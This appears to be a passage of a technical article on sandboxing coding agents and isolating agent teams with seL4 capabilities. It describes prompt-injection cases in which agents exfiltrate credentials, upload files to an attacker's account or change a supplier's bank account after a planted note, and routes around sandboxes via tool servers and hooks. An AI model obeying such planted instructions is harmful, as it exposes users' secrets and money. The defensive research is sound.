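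The design assumes that whoever types a command is allowed to use the files it names. With an agent, the model writes the command. If a prompt injection leads the model to request `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, a shell with the user's full authority would open the key and pass it to `cat`. The harness would therefore have to restrict the shell first, for example to the project directory and the installed tools. The shell could then give each command only part of this authority, which would protect the project from a buggy or malicious program but not from a harmful command that the agent chose.

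## The sandboxes built into coding agents

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Zed put all of a session's shell commands under one set of limits, which the operating system enforces. A least-authority shell would instead give each command its own descriptors. By default, commands in these agents can change little outside the project and need permission to use the network.

### Bubblewrap and namespaces

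On Linux, Claude Code, Codex and Zed use bubblewrap, an open-source program that starts a command in new namespaces. A process in its own mount namespace can have a different arrangement of files from the rest of the machine, and a process in its own network namespace can have no connection to the outside. This command, which extends an example from Zed's announcement of its sandbox, starts a shell that can change one project but not its Git data:

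```sh
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
      --dev /dev \
      --bind /home/ana/project /home/ana/project \
      --ro-bind /home/ana/project/.git /home/ana/project/.git \
      --unshare-net \
      -- bash
```

The first option makes the whole file system visible but read-only. Without it, bubblewrap wouldn't find bash. The second supplies basic devices such as `/dev/null`. The third mounts the project again on top as writable, and the fourth mounts its `.git` directory over that as read-only. The last option puts bash in an empty network namespace.

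Later mounts cover earlier ones, so a harness can make exceptions inside a directory, which it can't do with Landlock's rules. It can also hide a directory such as `~/.ssh` by mounting an empty one over it.

### A test run in Claude Code

Suppose Ana has turned on Claude Code's sandbox on Linux with the `/sandbox` command. The agent runs `pytest` in her project, and a test contributed by a stranger tries to modify her shell configuration and steal her SSH key.

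1. Claude Code's main process, which stays outside the sandbox, applies its permission rules and decides whether to run this command in the sandbox.
2. It starts pytest through bubblewrap, with write access to the working directory. Every program that pytest starts has the same limits.
3. pytest writes its cache in the project, which works.
4. The test tries to add a line to `~/.bashrc`. The file is on a read-only mount, so the kernel refuses with "Read-only file system".
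5. The test reads the SSH key. This succeeds, because the default settings restrict writing but not reading.
6. The test tries to upload the key. The only way out of the sandbox is a local socket connected to an egress proxy. The proxy receives the name of the destination, finds that Ana hasn't approved it and asks her. She refuses, and the upload fails.

The kernel controls access to the file, but the proxy, an ordinary program, controls which destination the agent can reach. In step 6, the kernel only blocks every other route. The proxy is therefore part of the trusted computing base.

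On macOS, Claude Code uses Seatbelt instead of bubblewrap. Anthropic argues that a sandbox on either system needs both file and network limits. An agent without network limits could leak a key, and one without file limits could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

An internal exercise at Anthropic shows why the network limit matters. *How we contain Claude across products*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, describes how a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access would have helped. The default sandbox lets commands read the credentials,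 so the network limit would have been the only protection against the theft.

### The same test in Codex

Codex sandboxes commands by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can write to the project and temporary directories, and have no network access unless Ana changes the settings.

On Linux, Codex uses bubblewrap to make the file system read-only, then makes the permitted directories writable. It places read-only mounts over `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` inside the project. Inside this sandbox, a helper program gives up the ability to gain privileges, installs a seccomp filter and starts pytest.

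The write to `~/.bashrc` fails, as it did in Claude Code. The test also can't add a script to `.git/hooks`, where it would run outside the sandbox at Ana's next commit. But `git commit` also has to write to `.git`, so the agent can't commit its own work without leaving the sandbox.

When the test tries to connect to a server, the seccomp filter blocks the connection. The filter can't distinguish between servers, so no one is asked about the destination. It also restricts io_uring, which could otherwise bypass it, according to a commit message in Navigara's *Michael Bolin* (2026), a listing of one developer's changes to Codex. If the task needs network access, the agent can ask for permission to run the command with it.

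Ana can turn on network access for all commands, but they can then reach any server unless she also turns on Codex's egress proxy, a separate setting. Turning on only the proxy does nothing. Someone who wants to let the agent install packages can easily give it access to every other server by mistake.

*Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that on macOS, Codex's Seatbelt profile blocks the network by leaving out any permission to use it. When the proxy is on, the profile allows connections only to the proxy's port on the same machine.

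Descriptions of Codex's Linux sandbox go out of date quickly. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) still listed Landlock and seccomp as its mechanisms in June 2026, but according to OpenAI's current documentation, Landlock is now only a fallback. In October, Codex's developers renamed parts of the code that still had "Landlock" in their names. The older Landlock code can't enforce every rule that bubblewrap can, such as a read-only directory inside a writable one.

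### What an egress proxy can check

A proxy that filters traffic only by domain can't block harmful requests to a domain it allows. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. Cowork's proxy allowed connections to Anthropic's API because the product can't work without it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it was designed to check only the destination.

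Anthropic now describes an entry on a list of approved domains as a capability grant, since it gives access to every function reachable at that domain. Its fix was to add a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine. The proxy is closer to a real capability than the list was, because it passes only API requests that carry the token issued to that machine and so blocks requests that use an attacker's key.

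A proxy that parses a protocol can make finer distinctions than the kernel can. The web version of Claude Code sends all Git traffic through a proxy that keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox. The proxy checks, among other things, that the agent pushes only to the configured branch.

Codex's proxy can also restrict where a credential works. Navigara's *viyatb-oai* (2026), a listing of another developer's changes, describes a feature that gives commands a placeholder instead of the real credential. The proxy inserts the real one when the request goes to a matching destination. This partly solves the earlier problem of giving an agent an API key for one upload. A thief can't use the placeholder elsewhere, but the agent can still use the key for other requests to the same service. For some shells, Codex can't substitute a placeholder and runs the command with the real credential.

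Researchers have found flaws in the sandbox software of coding agents, and the makers have fixed them. In Anthropic's experience, standard components such as seccomp and the virtual machine software held up, while its own code around them failed. The company recommends being wary of custom components. This advice is hard to follow for egress control, because a general-purpose proxy has no information about which account a request should use.

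### Building a sandbox on Windows

The Linux and macOS mechanisms don't exist on Windows, so Claude Code and Cursor need WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows, to use their sandboxes there. Zed also relies on WSL and doesn't sandbox other Windows shells. Codex has a native Windows sandbox, and *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (Wiesen, OpenAI) describes its development in detail.

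Wiesen considered and rejected three existing Windows features. AppContainer is for applications whose needs are known in advance, but an agent running arbitrary developer tools has needs that aren't. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, so it can't work directly on the user's files, and home editions of Windows don't include it. Integrity levels would have opened the project to every low-trust process on the machine.

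The first prototype used Windows' ordinary file permissions. Codex created an extra identity and gave it write access to the project, except for protected directories such as `.git`. It then ran commands under a "write-restricted token", which makes Windows check each write twice. The user must have permission to write to the file, and so must one of the identities listed in the token. A write to one of the user's other folders passes the first check but fails the second. As with Landlock, the extra rules can only remove permissions.

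The prototype's network limit was much weaker. Adding a firewall rule requires administrator rights, which OpenAI had wanted to avoid. So Codex set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address, and put a fake `ssh` program where the shell would find it before the real one. Any program that ignored these settings could still connect. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" and says it wasn't designed to withstand hostile code.

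The current version of Codex's Windows sandbox asks for administrator rights during set-up and creates two extra Windows users. Commands without network access run as one of them, and firewall rules block that user's outgoing traffic. In the older mode, sandboxed commands ran under the real user's account, so firewall rules couldn't single them out. Windows doesn't normally let one user read another's files, so the set-up program also has to grant the new users read access to the real user's profile and other directories. According to OpenAI, Codex keeps the older mode as a fallback for users who can't get administrator approval.

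Microsoft (2026) has since introduced Execution Containers (MXC), which let Windows itself enforce limits on agents. A commit message listed by Navigara shows that Codex now accepts MXC as a sandbox setting.

### Cursor and Zed

Cursor also uses Seatbelt on macOS, instead of the alternatives it considered. According to *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Containers would have limited agents to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

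On Linux, Cursor combines Landlock and seccomp directly. Its developers wanted to support `.cursorignore`, a file where users list what the agent shouldn't see, but found no open-source sandbox that did. On macOS, Seatbelt can check each path against the list when a program requests it. Linux offers no easy way to do this because a seccomp filter can't read paths. Cursor therefore searches for the ignored files before a command starts and covers them with copies that the command can't read. The search is the slowest part of the Linux sandbox.

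Zed has sandboxed its agent's terminal and fetch tools by default since version 1.14. The agent can't write outside the project or to `.git`, and has no network access until the user grants it.

| Product | macOS | Linux | Windows | Read-only Git data in the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Seatbelt | bubblewrap | WSL2 only | Hooks and settings |
| Codex | Seatbelt | bubblewrap and seccomp | Native sandbox or WSL2 | All of `.git` |
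| Cursor | Seatbelt | Landlock and seccomp | WSL2 only | Hooks and settings |
| Zed | Seatbelt | bubblewrap | WSL only | All of `.git` |

Protecting only Git's hooks and settings lets the agent commit, but it requires the developers to know every file in `.git` that could cause harm later. Protecting the whole directory is safer but more disruptive.

The same choice arises for the agent's own files. Cursor's published macOS sandbox rules make most of the `.cursor` directory read-only but leave its rules, commands and skills writable. This lets the agent write down a project rule when a user asks, but an agent that has followed a prompt injection could also leave instructions for later sessions. Anthropic expects such instructions to become a larger problem as agents keep more state between sessions.

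### What stays outside the boundary

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the built-in file tools, tool servers and hooks run outside it, directly on the user's machine. Tool servers are programs that give an agent more tools, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and hooks are commands that run automatically at certain points in a session. Permission rules can stop a built-in tool from editing `~/.bashrc`, but the sandbox's kernel limits don't apply to that tool.

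This leaves an indirect way around the network limit. If the agent runs `cat` on a private key inside the sandbox, the output goes back to the model. The model could then pass the key to a tool server that has its own internet connection, and the sandbox wouldn't block either step. The key would also reach the model provider, such as Anthropic, because everything the agent reads becomes part of the model's input.

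For these reasons, Anthropic says the built-in sandbox isn't sufficient for fully unattended runs. It offers the underlying software separately as a "sandbox runtime", still in beta, that can contain the whole Claude Code process, including its tool servers and hooks. Claude Code needs write access to its own configuration to work inside the runtime, so a session could add a hook or permission rule that takes effect in a later session outside it. The runtime automatically blocks writes to some configuration files, but the user has to block the others.

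Codex's sandbox settings don't cover tool servers, app connectors or browser tools either. Since October 2026, Codex has been able to send a local tool server the current call's limits and the location of a program that can enforce them. The server can then start its own commands under those limits, but only if its developer wrote it to do so.

Even a sandbox around the whole agent can't control what happens later to the files the agent writes. Zed's example is `build.rs`, the build script of a Rust project. A sandboxed agent can write harmful code there, and when the user later types `cargo run` in an ordinary terminal, the code runs with the user's full authority. Some code editors also build parts of a Rust project automatically, so the code may run without the user typing a command. Making the `.git` directory read-only prevents one such attack, but a coding agent still has to be able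 to write code that somebody will eventually run.

### Requests for wider access

All four products let the user make exceptions. In Zed, the agent requests specific privileges and gives a reason, which the user sees in the approval prompt. The agent can't request write access to `.git`. After the user approves a directory, Zed has to make sure nobody replaces it with a link to another directory before the command starts.

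In Codex, a user can either expand the sandbox's permissions or write a rule that lets one kind of command run outside it. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a rule as often preferable to "broadly expanding access". A rule affects fewer commands, but any command that matches it runs with no kernel limits. For a command such as `npm install`, which runs third-party code, it would be safer to keep the sandbox and allow access to the package registry's domain.

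Codex can also send approval requests to a second agent instead of to the user. This reviewer looks for signs of data theft, attempts to find credentials, destructive actions and lasting changes to security settings. It refuses the most serious cases and requires clear authorisation from the user for other high-risk actions. It doesn't review actions that stay within the sandbox, so it won't catch harmful actions that poorly chosen sandbox limits allow.

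Anthropic identifies the process that grants exceptions as a weakness of Claude Code's design. The process can run any command without the sandbox, so an attacker only needs a persuasive prompt or a tired user's click. Claude Cowork originally had no such process. The whole agent ran in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, and only the user's chosen folder and Claude's configuration were visible from inside. Anthropic chose this design because office workers can't be expected to judge whether a complicated `find` command is safe.

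Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine because Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Code that the agent writes still runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic also moved local tool servers out, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the user's computer. Anthropic considers the loss of security from moving the loop minimal, but the new design is less simple than the original. The virtual machine also hides the agent's activity from the security software that companies install on employees' computers. Administrators can export event logs, but these don't replace live monitoring.

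### Unclear refusals and broken tools

At first, Cursor's agents often didn't recognise a sandbox refusal. Betts and colleagues found that an agent would repeat a blocked command without asking for wider access. Cursor's developers rewrote the tool's description to explain the limits and changed its output to name the limit that caused a failure. In some cases, they also included a recommendation to ask for more access. Agents then recovered from these failures much better and scored higher on Cursor's internal benchmark.

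Better explanations don't help when a legitimate command can't work in the sandbox. Betts and colleagues note that even basic test and build steps often need unexpected privileges. Programs that don't support proxies also commonly cause problems. In November 2026, Codex's developers added a Linux option that captures such a program's connections and sends them through the proxy. The option is off by default and requires access to a special network device.

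Sometimes the sandbox doesn't start. Bubblewrap usually relies on user namespaces, which Ubuntu 24.04 restricts for ordinary programs. Codex users on that version may have to install an additional security profile. They can also turn off Ubuntu's restriction for the whole machine, but that would expose more of the kernel to every program.

Bubblewrap can also fail inside a Docker container, where many companies run their development tools. In that case, OpenAI advises configuring the container to provide the necessary isolation and turning off Codex's own sandbox. Claude Code has a setting for a weaker sandbox inside containers. The agent can still access the project's files and any credentials inside the container, so the container's own limits matter more.

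The same rule may also protect less on Linux than on macOS. Anthropic's sandbox runtime has a rule on both systems that makes Git hooks read-only. On macOS, Seatbelt checks the rule at every write, so it covers a repository that the agent clones during the session. On Linux, the runtime lists the protected paths when it starts, so the list doesn't include a repository cloned later. Codex has a similar limit on Linux and Windows for rules that hide files by pattern, such as every file ending in `.env`, because it has to find the matching files before the sandbox starts.

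A documented setting may not work as described. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to Codex, warned that in April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on the computer, whatever the configuration. OpenAI's newer permission profiles, still in beta, offer rules to deny reading. Users can check whether a file is blocked by running `cat` on it through Codex's `sandbox` command, which applies the sandbox without involving a model.

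Codex's cloud version avoids some compatibility problems by running each task in two phases. The first phase installs packages, and has access to the network and any secrets the user has configured. Codex removes the secrets and, by default, network access before the agent starts in the second phase. This protects the secrets from the agent but not from a malicious package that runs code during set-up.

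### What the 84% and 40% figures measure

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. For Cursor, Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Both figures measure interruptions, not the accidents or attacks that a sandbox prevented. A sandbox that allowed everything could also eliminate all prompts.

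The two percentages also don't show that Anthropic's sandbox is twice as good, because Anthropic's figure comes from its own staff and Cursor's from its agents, and a product that prompted more often to begin with has more prompts to remove. Cursor's comparison could reflect differences in the work, since only a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox. If people turned it off for tasks that need the network, the sandboxed tasks would have had fewer reasons to stop.

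Fewer prompts could still make users safer, because people in Anthropic's tester study caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. These figures don't show whether users would pay more attention to the prompts that remain. Anthropic's usage data suggest that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works.

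### Sandlock's fixed rules and supervisor

Wang and Zheng designed the research sandbox Sandlock to give finer control without the overhead of a container. The kernel alone enforces rules that can be settled before a command starts, such as a list of writable directories, and the supervisor decides whatever depends on the program's later behaviour. When neither can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the operation.

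In Sandlock, a rule that allows connections to port 443 on any server needs only Landlock, while a rule that names a server needs the supervisor. Sandlock looks up the server's address once at the start and keeps using it, so an attacker can't later point an approved name at another machine. Rules can also restrict web requests by type and path, in which case the requests go through a local proxy. Such a rule might have stopped the uploads from Claude Cowork, provided Cowork itself didn't need to upload files. But for the proxy to read encrypted requests, the sandboxed program would have to trust a certificate from Sandlock.

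Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds when it starts a command. In Wang and Zheng's test with `echo`, which just prints its arguments, Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. Sandlock's short startup time makes it practical for agents that run dozens of short commands a minute to use a fresh sandbox for each one. A database ran as fast under Sandlock's default fixed rules as it did without a sandbox, within measurement error.

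Sandlock refuses to run if the kernel lacks the features it needs, unlike programs that follow Landlock's best-effort advice. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of its file, network and resource limits, and all gave the expected result. The checks show that the rules work in simple cases, but they don't test the supervisor against a determined attacker.

Sandlock can also hold back a command's changes to files. The command runs as if it had changed the project, but the harness can inspect the changes before keeping or discarding them. This gives the user something more informative to approve than a line of shell code. Holding back changes doesn't work for network requests, which Sandlock can't undo.

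Different stages of one task can have different limits. A harness could let one program read private data but not use the network. That program would pass its output through a pipe to a second program, which can use the network but can't open the private files. An attacker who takes over the second program can leak only what the first one sent. However, the first program could still put private data into the pipe. The developer also has to divide the task so that no stage needs both private data and network access.

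## Giving each agent its own capabilities on seL4

The sandboxes in coding agents are no more secure than the kernel that enforces them, and the Linux, macOS and Windows kernels are far too large for anyone to check in full. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents built working exploits for 948 different Linux flaws in one scan, at about $1,280 each. An agent with root privileges can usually escape a sandbox that the same kernel enforces, although a good syscall filter may block some of the calls an exploit needs.

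*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes an attempt to restrict agents using a much smaller kernel. Each agent and tool runs as a separate program with its own capabilities, so an agent can use only the tools, and contact only the agents, that a developer has connected it to. Alhindi knows of no earlier work that runs teams of language model agents on seL4.

### A kernel with machine-checked proofs

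seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does little more than separate programs' memory, pass messages between them and share out processor time. File systems, network software and device drivers run as ordinary programs on top of it. This keeps the verified code to about 10,000 lines. Capsicum adds rights to Unix's file descriptors, whereas on seL4 a program needs a capability for everything it uses, including memory.

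In 2009, seL4's developers completed a proof that its C code does exactly what a formal specification describes. The program Isabelle/HOL checks the proof. According to the seL4 project, nobody has since found a case where the verified code departs from the specification. Later security proofs cover integrity, which means that a program can change only what its capabilities allow, and confidentiality, which means that it can learn only what they allow. For some processors, a further proof shows that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

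According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, all of these proofs assume that the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. They also assume that devices that write directly to memory, as many network cards do, don't misbehave. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing channels, through which a program infers secrets from how long operations take. It also applies only between groups of programs that the kernel runs in separate time slots, so it doesn't cover two agents in the same group.

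Each proof also covers only certain processors and build settings. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, announced in August that it had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. But Alhindi's agents run on 64-bit Arm with a variant of seL4 called MCS, which gives finer control over processor time. Proofcraft finished verifying MCS for RISC-V processors in June, while seL4's *Microkit User Manual (v2.3.0)* gives 2027 as the target for verifying it on 64-bit Arm.

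### One protection domain for each agent and tool

Alhindi's main example is a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. The user talks to a coordinator, which divides up the work. An email agent reads the suppliers' messages and passes on their invoices. An invoice agent compares the invoices with the firm's orders and delivery receipts, an approval agent approves payments, and a payment agent makes them. The team has five tools: the mailbox, the firm's records, a calculator, a ledger of who did what, and the bank.

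Each agent and each tool has its own protection domain, a program with separate memory and capabilities. Microkit, a toolkit for building systems on seL4, creates these domains and the channels between them. An agent's domain contains a short Python loop that sends the conversation to a model and carries out the action the model returns. A tool's domain contains a small C program. The bank tool has four functions, each with its own channel.

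Suppose the payment agent's model decides to pay an approved invoice:

1. The agent's loop sends a short message on its channel for the bank's `execute_payment` function.
2. The kernel checks that the agent's domain holds a capability for this channel. The email agent holds only the one for the mailbox, so if an email persuades it to pay someone, it has nothing to pay with.
3. The kernel switches to the bank's program and delivers the message with a badge, a number attached to the capability when the system starts. The agent can't change it.
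4. The bank looks up the badge in a table. From this it knows that the payment agent is calling and which function it may use.

The approval agent can approve payments but not make them, and the payment agent can make them but not approve them, so an attacker who hijacks only one of them can't complete a payment. Badges also let the ledger record the real caller even if a hijacked agent claims to be another one. The kernel controls which channels an agent can use, but it has no built-in definition of a payment. The bank's own code has to perform the right function for each badge, so the tools are part of the trusted computing base.

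Agents can't hand work to each other in the same way, because the caller has to wait for the reply, which may take several minutes. Instead, each pair of agents that may work together shares two regions of memory. One agent writes tasks in the first region, and the other writes its replies in the second. If an agent tries to write to a region it is only allowed to read, the kernel stops it and notifies a supervisor program, which leaves that agent stopped while the others keep running.

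Capabilities also limit processor time. Each agent has a budget of 20 milliseconds per scheduling period, and a tool uses the calling agent's budget while it runs, so a hijacked agent that floods the bank with requests uses up only its own budget.

Separate tool domains can also limit what an agent can do with a user's credentials. Alhindi cites an attack in which an agent read a planted instruction in a public GitHub project and copied data from the user's private projects into a public page. The agent's access token covered both the public and private projects. A tool could hold the token and offer separate functions for each kind of project. An agent reading strangers' comments could then be given only the public functions, leaving it no way to request private data.

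### Checking a whole team before it starts

The developer describes the team in a policy file. This is the coordinator's entry, slightly shortened:

```json
{"name": "coordinator",
 "control": true,
 "tools": ["ledger", "bank_status", "add_payee"],
 "peers": ["invoice", "approval", "payment"]}
```

The `control` setting lets the coordinator ask the supervisor to stop another agent, and `peers` lists the agents to which it can give work. Alhindi's generator turns the file into a description of the whole system. Microkit then builds the system and writes a report of every capability in it. This team, with its drivers and network software, has 22 protection domains and 43 channels. Its report is 60,207 lines long, which is more than anyone will read in full, but a program can read it.

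The program that reads the report applies a guideline from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Meta advises that, until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things in one session: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise the agent. Meta presents the rule as an addition to least privilege. The rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes, and it can fail if the supervising user approves everything.

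Alhindi labels the tools' functions U for untrusted input, P for private data and C for changing state or sending something out. No agent in the team has all three:

| Agent | U | P | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Mailbox | – | – |
| Invoice | – | Records | Ledger |
| Coordinator | – | Bank status | Payee list, ledger, stopping agents |
| Approval | – | Records | Approvals, ledger |
| Payment | – | Bank status | Payments, ledger |

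But the agents pass text to each other, so an instruction in an email can reach an agent that never reads email. The check therefore builds a graph. It draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to memory that the second reads, or to a tool that the second reads from. *R*(U) is the set of agents that untrusted text can reach along these arrows, including those that read it directly. *R*(P) is the same for private data, and *F*(*a*) is the set of functions that agent *a* can call. The team breaks the rule if this condition is true:

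```
∃ a ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P)  such that  F(a) carries C
```

Untrusted text and private data can both reach the same agent, and that agent can change state or send something out.

In the original team, an email's text can pass from the email agent to the invoice agent and then to the coordinator. The invoice agent also writes notes in the ledger, which the approval and payment agents read, so untrusted text can reach all five agents. The check flags four of them because they also have private data and can change state.

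This graph is more trustworthy than a diagram drawn by the team's developer, because the kernel blocks any channel or memory access that isn't in the system description. But a person still has to choose the labels, and the check can't detect a wrong one. The check also leaves out the relay, a program outside seL4 that passes every agent's conversation to the model provider. Alhindi assumes the relay can be trusted. The warnings are coarse because writing a line in the ledger and paying an invoice both count as changing state, so the check flags both the invoice agent and the payment agent.

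To fix the team, Alhindi replaced the email agent with an extractor, a small program without a model. It reads each email and returns only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, or reports that the email isn't an invoice. The check treats these fields as safe, so untrusted text no longer reaches any agent and the team passes. That result depends on the extractor's code being correct.

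An extractor works here because the team needs only a few fields. To summarise a customer's complaint, however, a model has to read it. The developer then has to remove private data or the power to act from the agents that model can reach, or cut the links between them. The check can show whether a proposed change is enough.

### Forty runs with a planted instruction

Alhindi tested both teams with a malicious email from a supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the supplier's mailbox. The email contained a genuine invoice that matched an order, and announced that the supplier had a new bank account. A note addressed to any AI assistant claimed that the firm's owner had confirmed the new account by phone, and asked the assistant to update the supplier's account details before approving the invoice. The inbox also held legitimate invoices from two other suppliers. The user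 asked the coordinator to process everything.

In 40 runs of the original team, the note reached the coordinator 23 times, and in 7 of those runs the coordinator changed the supplier's account. Once it also replaced the accounts of the two honest suppliers. The team never paid the attacker, because it had approved each invoice with the old account before the coordinator made the change. But the next payment would have gone to the new account.

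In 40 runs of the redesigned team, no part of the note reached an agent and no account changed. These runs alone would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%. The stronger evidence is that no model could read the note, so none could act on it.

However, the extractor also discards genuine notices of a new bank account, so the user would have to pass these on. It can't detect false invoices either. If a supplier bills for goods that never arrived, the invoice agent has to catch this, and no capability prevents the approval agent from approving the invoice.

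### Limiting functions in AgentDojo

The accounts team faced only one attack email, so Alhindi ran a broader test with the benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It gives an agent tasks in simulated settings such as a bank or a Slack workplace chat. A user task might be to pay the bill in a certain file, and an attacker's goal might be to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Each test case combines one user task with one attacker's goal, and hides the attacker's instruction in data that the agent reads during the task. Ordinary code then checks the simulated setting to see whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because the planted instruction might fool it too.

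Alhindi ran the banking and Slack parts. Banking has 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, and Slack has 21 and 5. Pairing each task with each goal in the same part gives 249 test cases. The simulated world stayed outside seL4, and only the agent ran in a protection domain. To use a function, the agent called a proxy program on that function's channel. If the kernel allowed the call, the proxy issued a signed ticket and the simulation ran the function once.

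In one set-up, the agent had a channel for every function. In the other, it had channels only for the functions that the task needed. The model, GPT-4o-mini, saw descriptions of all functions in both, so a fooled model could still request a function that its domain didn't hold. Alhindi ran every case three times:

| | Every function | Only the task's functions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 48% | 7% |
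| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |

When the agent ran outside seL4 with every function, attacks succeeded in 52% of cases. Moving the agent to seL4 therefore made little difference until Alhindi also removed functions. The kernel blocked all 2,095 calls that the fooled model made to functions its domain didn't hold.

Some individual results changed by chance, because the model doesn't always respond the same way. With every function available, 358 attacks succeeded over the three runs. With only the task's functions, the kernel stopped 233 of these, and another 90 failed without the kernel blocking anything, for example because the model ignored the planted text that time. Chance can also help an attack succeed, but only 17 attacks that had failed with every function available succeeded with the restricted set. Those 17 and the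 35 that succeeded in both setups make up the 7%.

The share of tasks completed fell from 68% to 58%. The drop wasn't statistically significant, but an experiment with only 37 tasks could easily miss a real loss, and ten percentage points would matter to users. A task can fail when the model tries a function it doesn't need and the kernel refuses the call. Alhindi showed the model every function to keep the comparison fair. In ordinary use, a developer could hide the unavailable functions, which might prevent some of these failures.

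A fooled model may also carry out an attack badly, so Alhindi tested the permissions against a more capable opponent by replacing the model with a script that did the user's task and then made every call the attacker's goal required. This represents an attacker who controls the agent's code, perhaps through a malicious plugin. When the script was allowed to call every function, it succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases. When it was allowed to call only the task's functions, the kernel stopped 181 of those 248 attacks (73%), including 68% in banking and 80% in Slack.

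The other 67 attacks, 27% of the total, are a better measure than the 7% of what the permissions leave open, because they don't depend on how easily a particular model is fooled. Even 27% may be too low for real attackers, because AgentDojo fixes its goals in advance, while an attacker who knew the agent's permissions could choose a goal they allow.

### The payment goes to the wrong account

Every attack that succeeded against the limited agent used only functions that the user's task needed. In about half of the successful attacks on the model, the function was `send_money`. An agent needs `send_money` to pay a bill, and the capability for it allows payments to anyone. If the planted instruction supplies the attacker's account number, the kernel handles the call as it would handle the payment the user wanted.

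Narrower capabilities could help in some cases. A bank tool could offer one channel for paying the landlord and another for paying the electricity company, with the account numbers stored in the tool. An agent that pays the rent would then hold a capability only for the first. This doesn't work when the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file, because the recipient's account number is in the file and isn't known when the system hands out capabilities. The attacker may also have planted the instruction in that file.

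Another partial solution is the bank's list of payees in the accounts team. The bank pays suppliers at the accounts on this list, so the payment agent can't simply supply a different account number. But someone has to maintain the list, and the coordinator changed it in 7 of the 40 runs. Alhindi suggests adding a trusted program that agents can't bypass, which would check a call's arguments or where its data came from.

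In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo. Instructions planted in a tool's output succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 44% of banking cases and 64% of Slack cases, but never against GPT-5.4. With a model like GPT-5.4, the kernel in Alhindi's experiment would have had far fewer attacks to stop. However, when Sakib and colleagues moved the same text to a tool's description, it succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 18% of banking cases and 29% of Slack cases. A low success rate for one kind of attack is therefore a poor reason to give an agent every function.

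Function-level capabilities can't stop many of the attacks that still work on recent models. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang et al., 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In the AgentDojo benchmark, the usual attacks succeeded in at most 2.2% of single attempts. Instructions for an incorrect step close to the user's task, such as scheduling the right payment for the wrong date, succeeded in 3% to 16%. The two rates use different tests of success, so the comparison is rough. Function-level capabilities can't prevent the wrong date because the agent needs the same function to schedule the payment correctly.

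### From a prototype to a working system

The 7% and 73% figures also depend on permissions that match each task unusually closely. Alhindi took these permissions from AgentDojo's reference solutions, which list the calls that complete each task, and describes this as a best case. Real requests don't come with such a list. Someone granting functions before knowing the task would probably grant more, and more attacks would then succeed.

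Microkit also fixes every capability before the system starts. This suits an accounts team that does the same job every day. A general assistant would need either a separate agent prepared for each kind of task or a system that grants and withdraws capabilities as it runs. seL4 itself allows capabilities to change at runtime, but the check would then have to account for those changes, and the developer could no longer examine the complete policy in advance.

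seL4's proofs don't cover the prototype. It is a debug build, and seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists debugging interfaces among the features that no proof includes. It uses the MCS kernel on 64-bit Arm, whose proof isn't finished, and nobody has fully verified Microkit's set-up code. The whole system also runs inside QEMU, a program that imitates a computer, and QEMU decides what the agents can reach on the network. The relay, which holds the API key and sees every conversation, is outside seL4 too. The prototype's trusted computing base is therefore far larger than the 10,000-line kernel. Alhindi proposes moving the relay into a virtual machine on seL4.

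Alhindi didn't measure speed, because timings from an emulator wouldn't apply to real hardware. The kernel's checks probably take little time compared with how long an agent waits for its model to respond.

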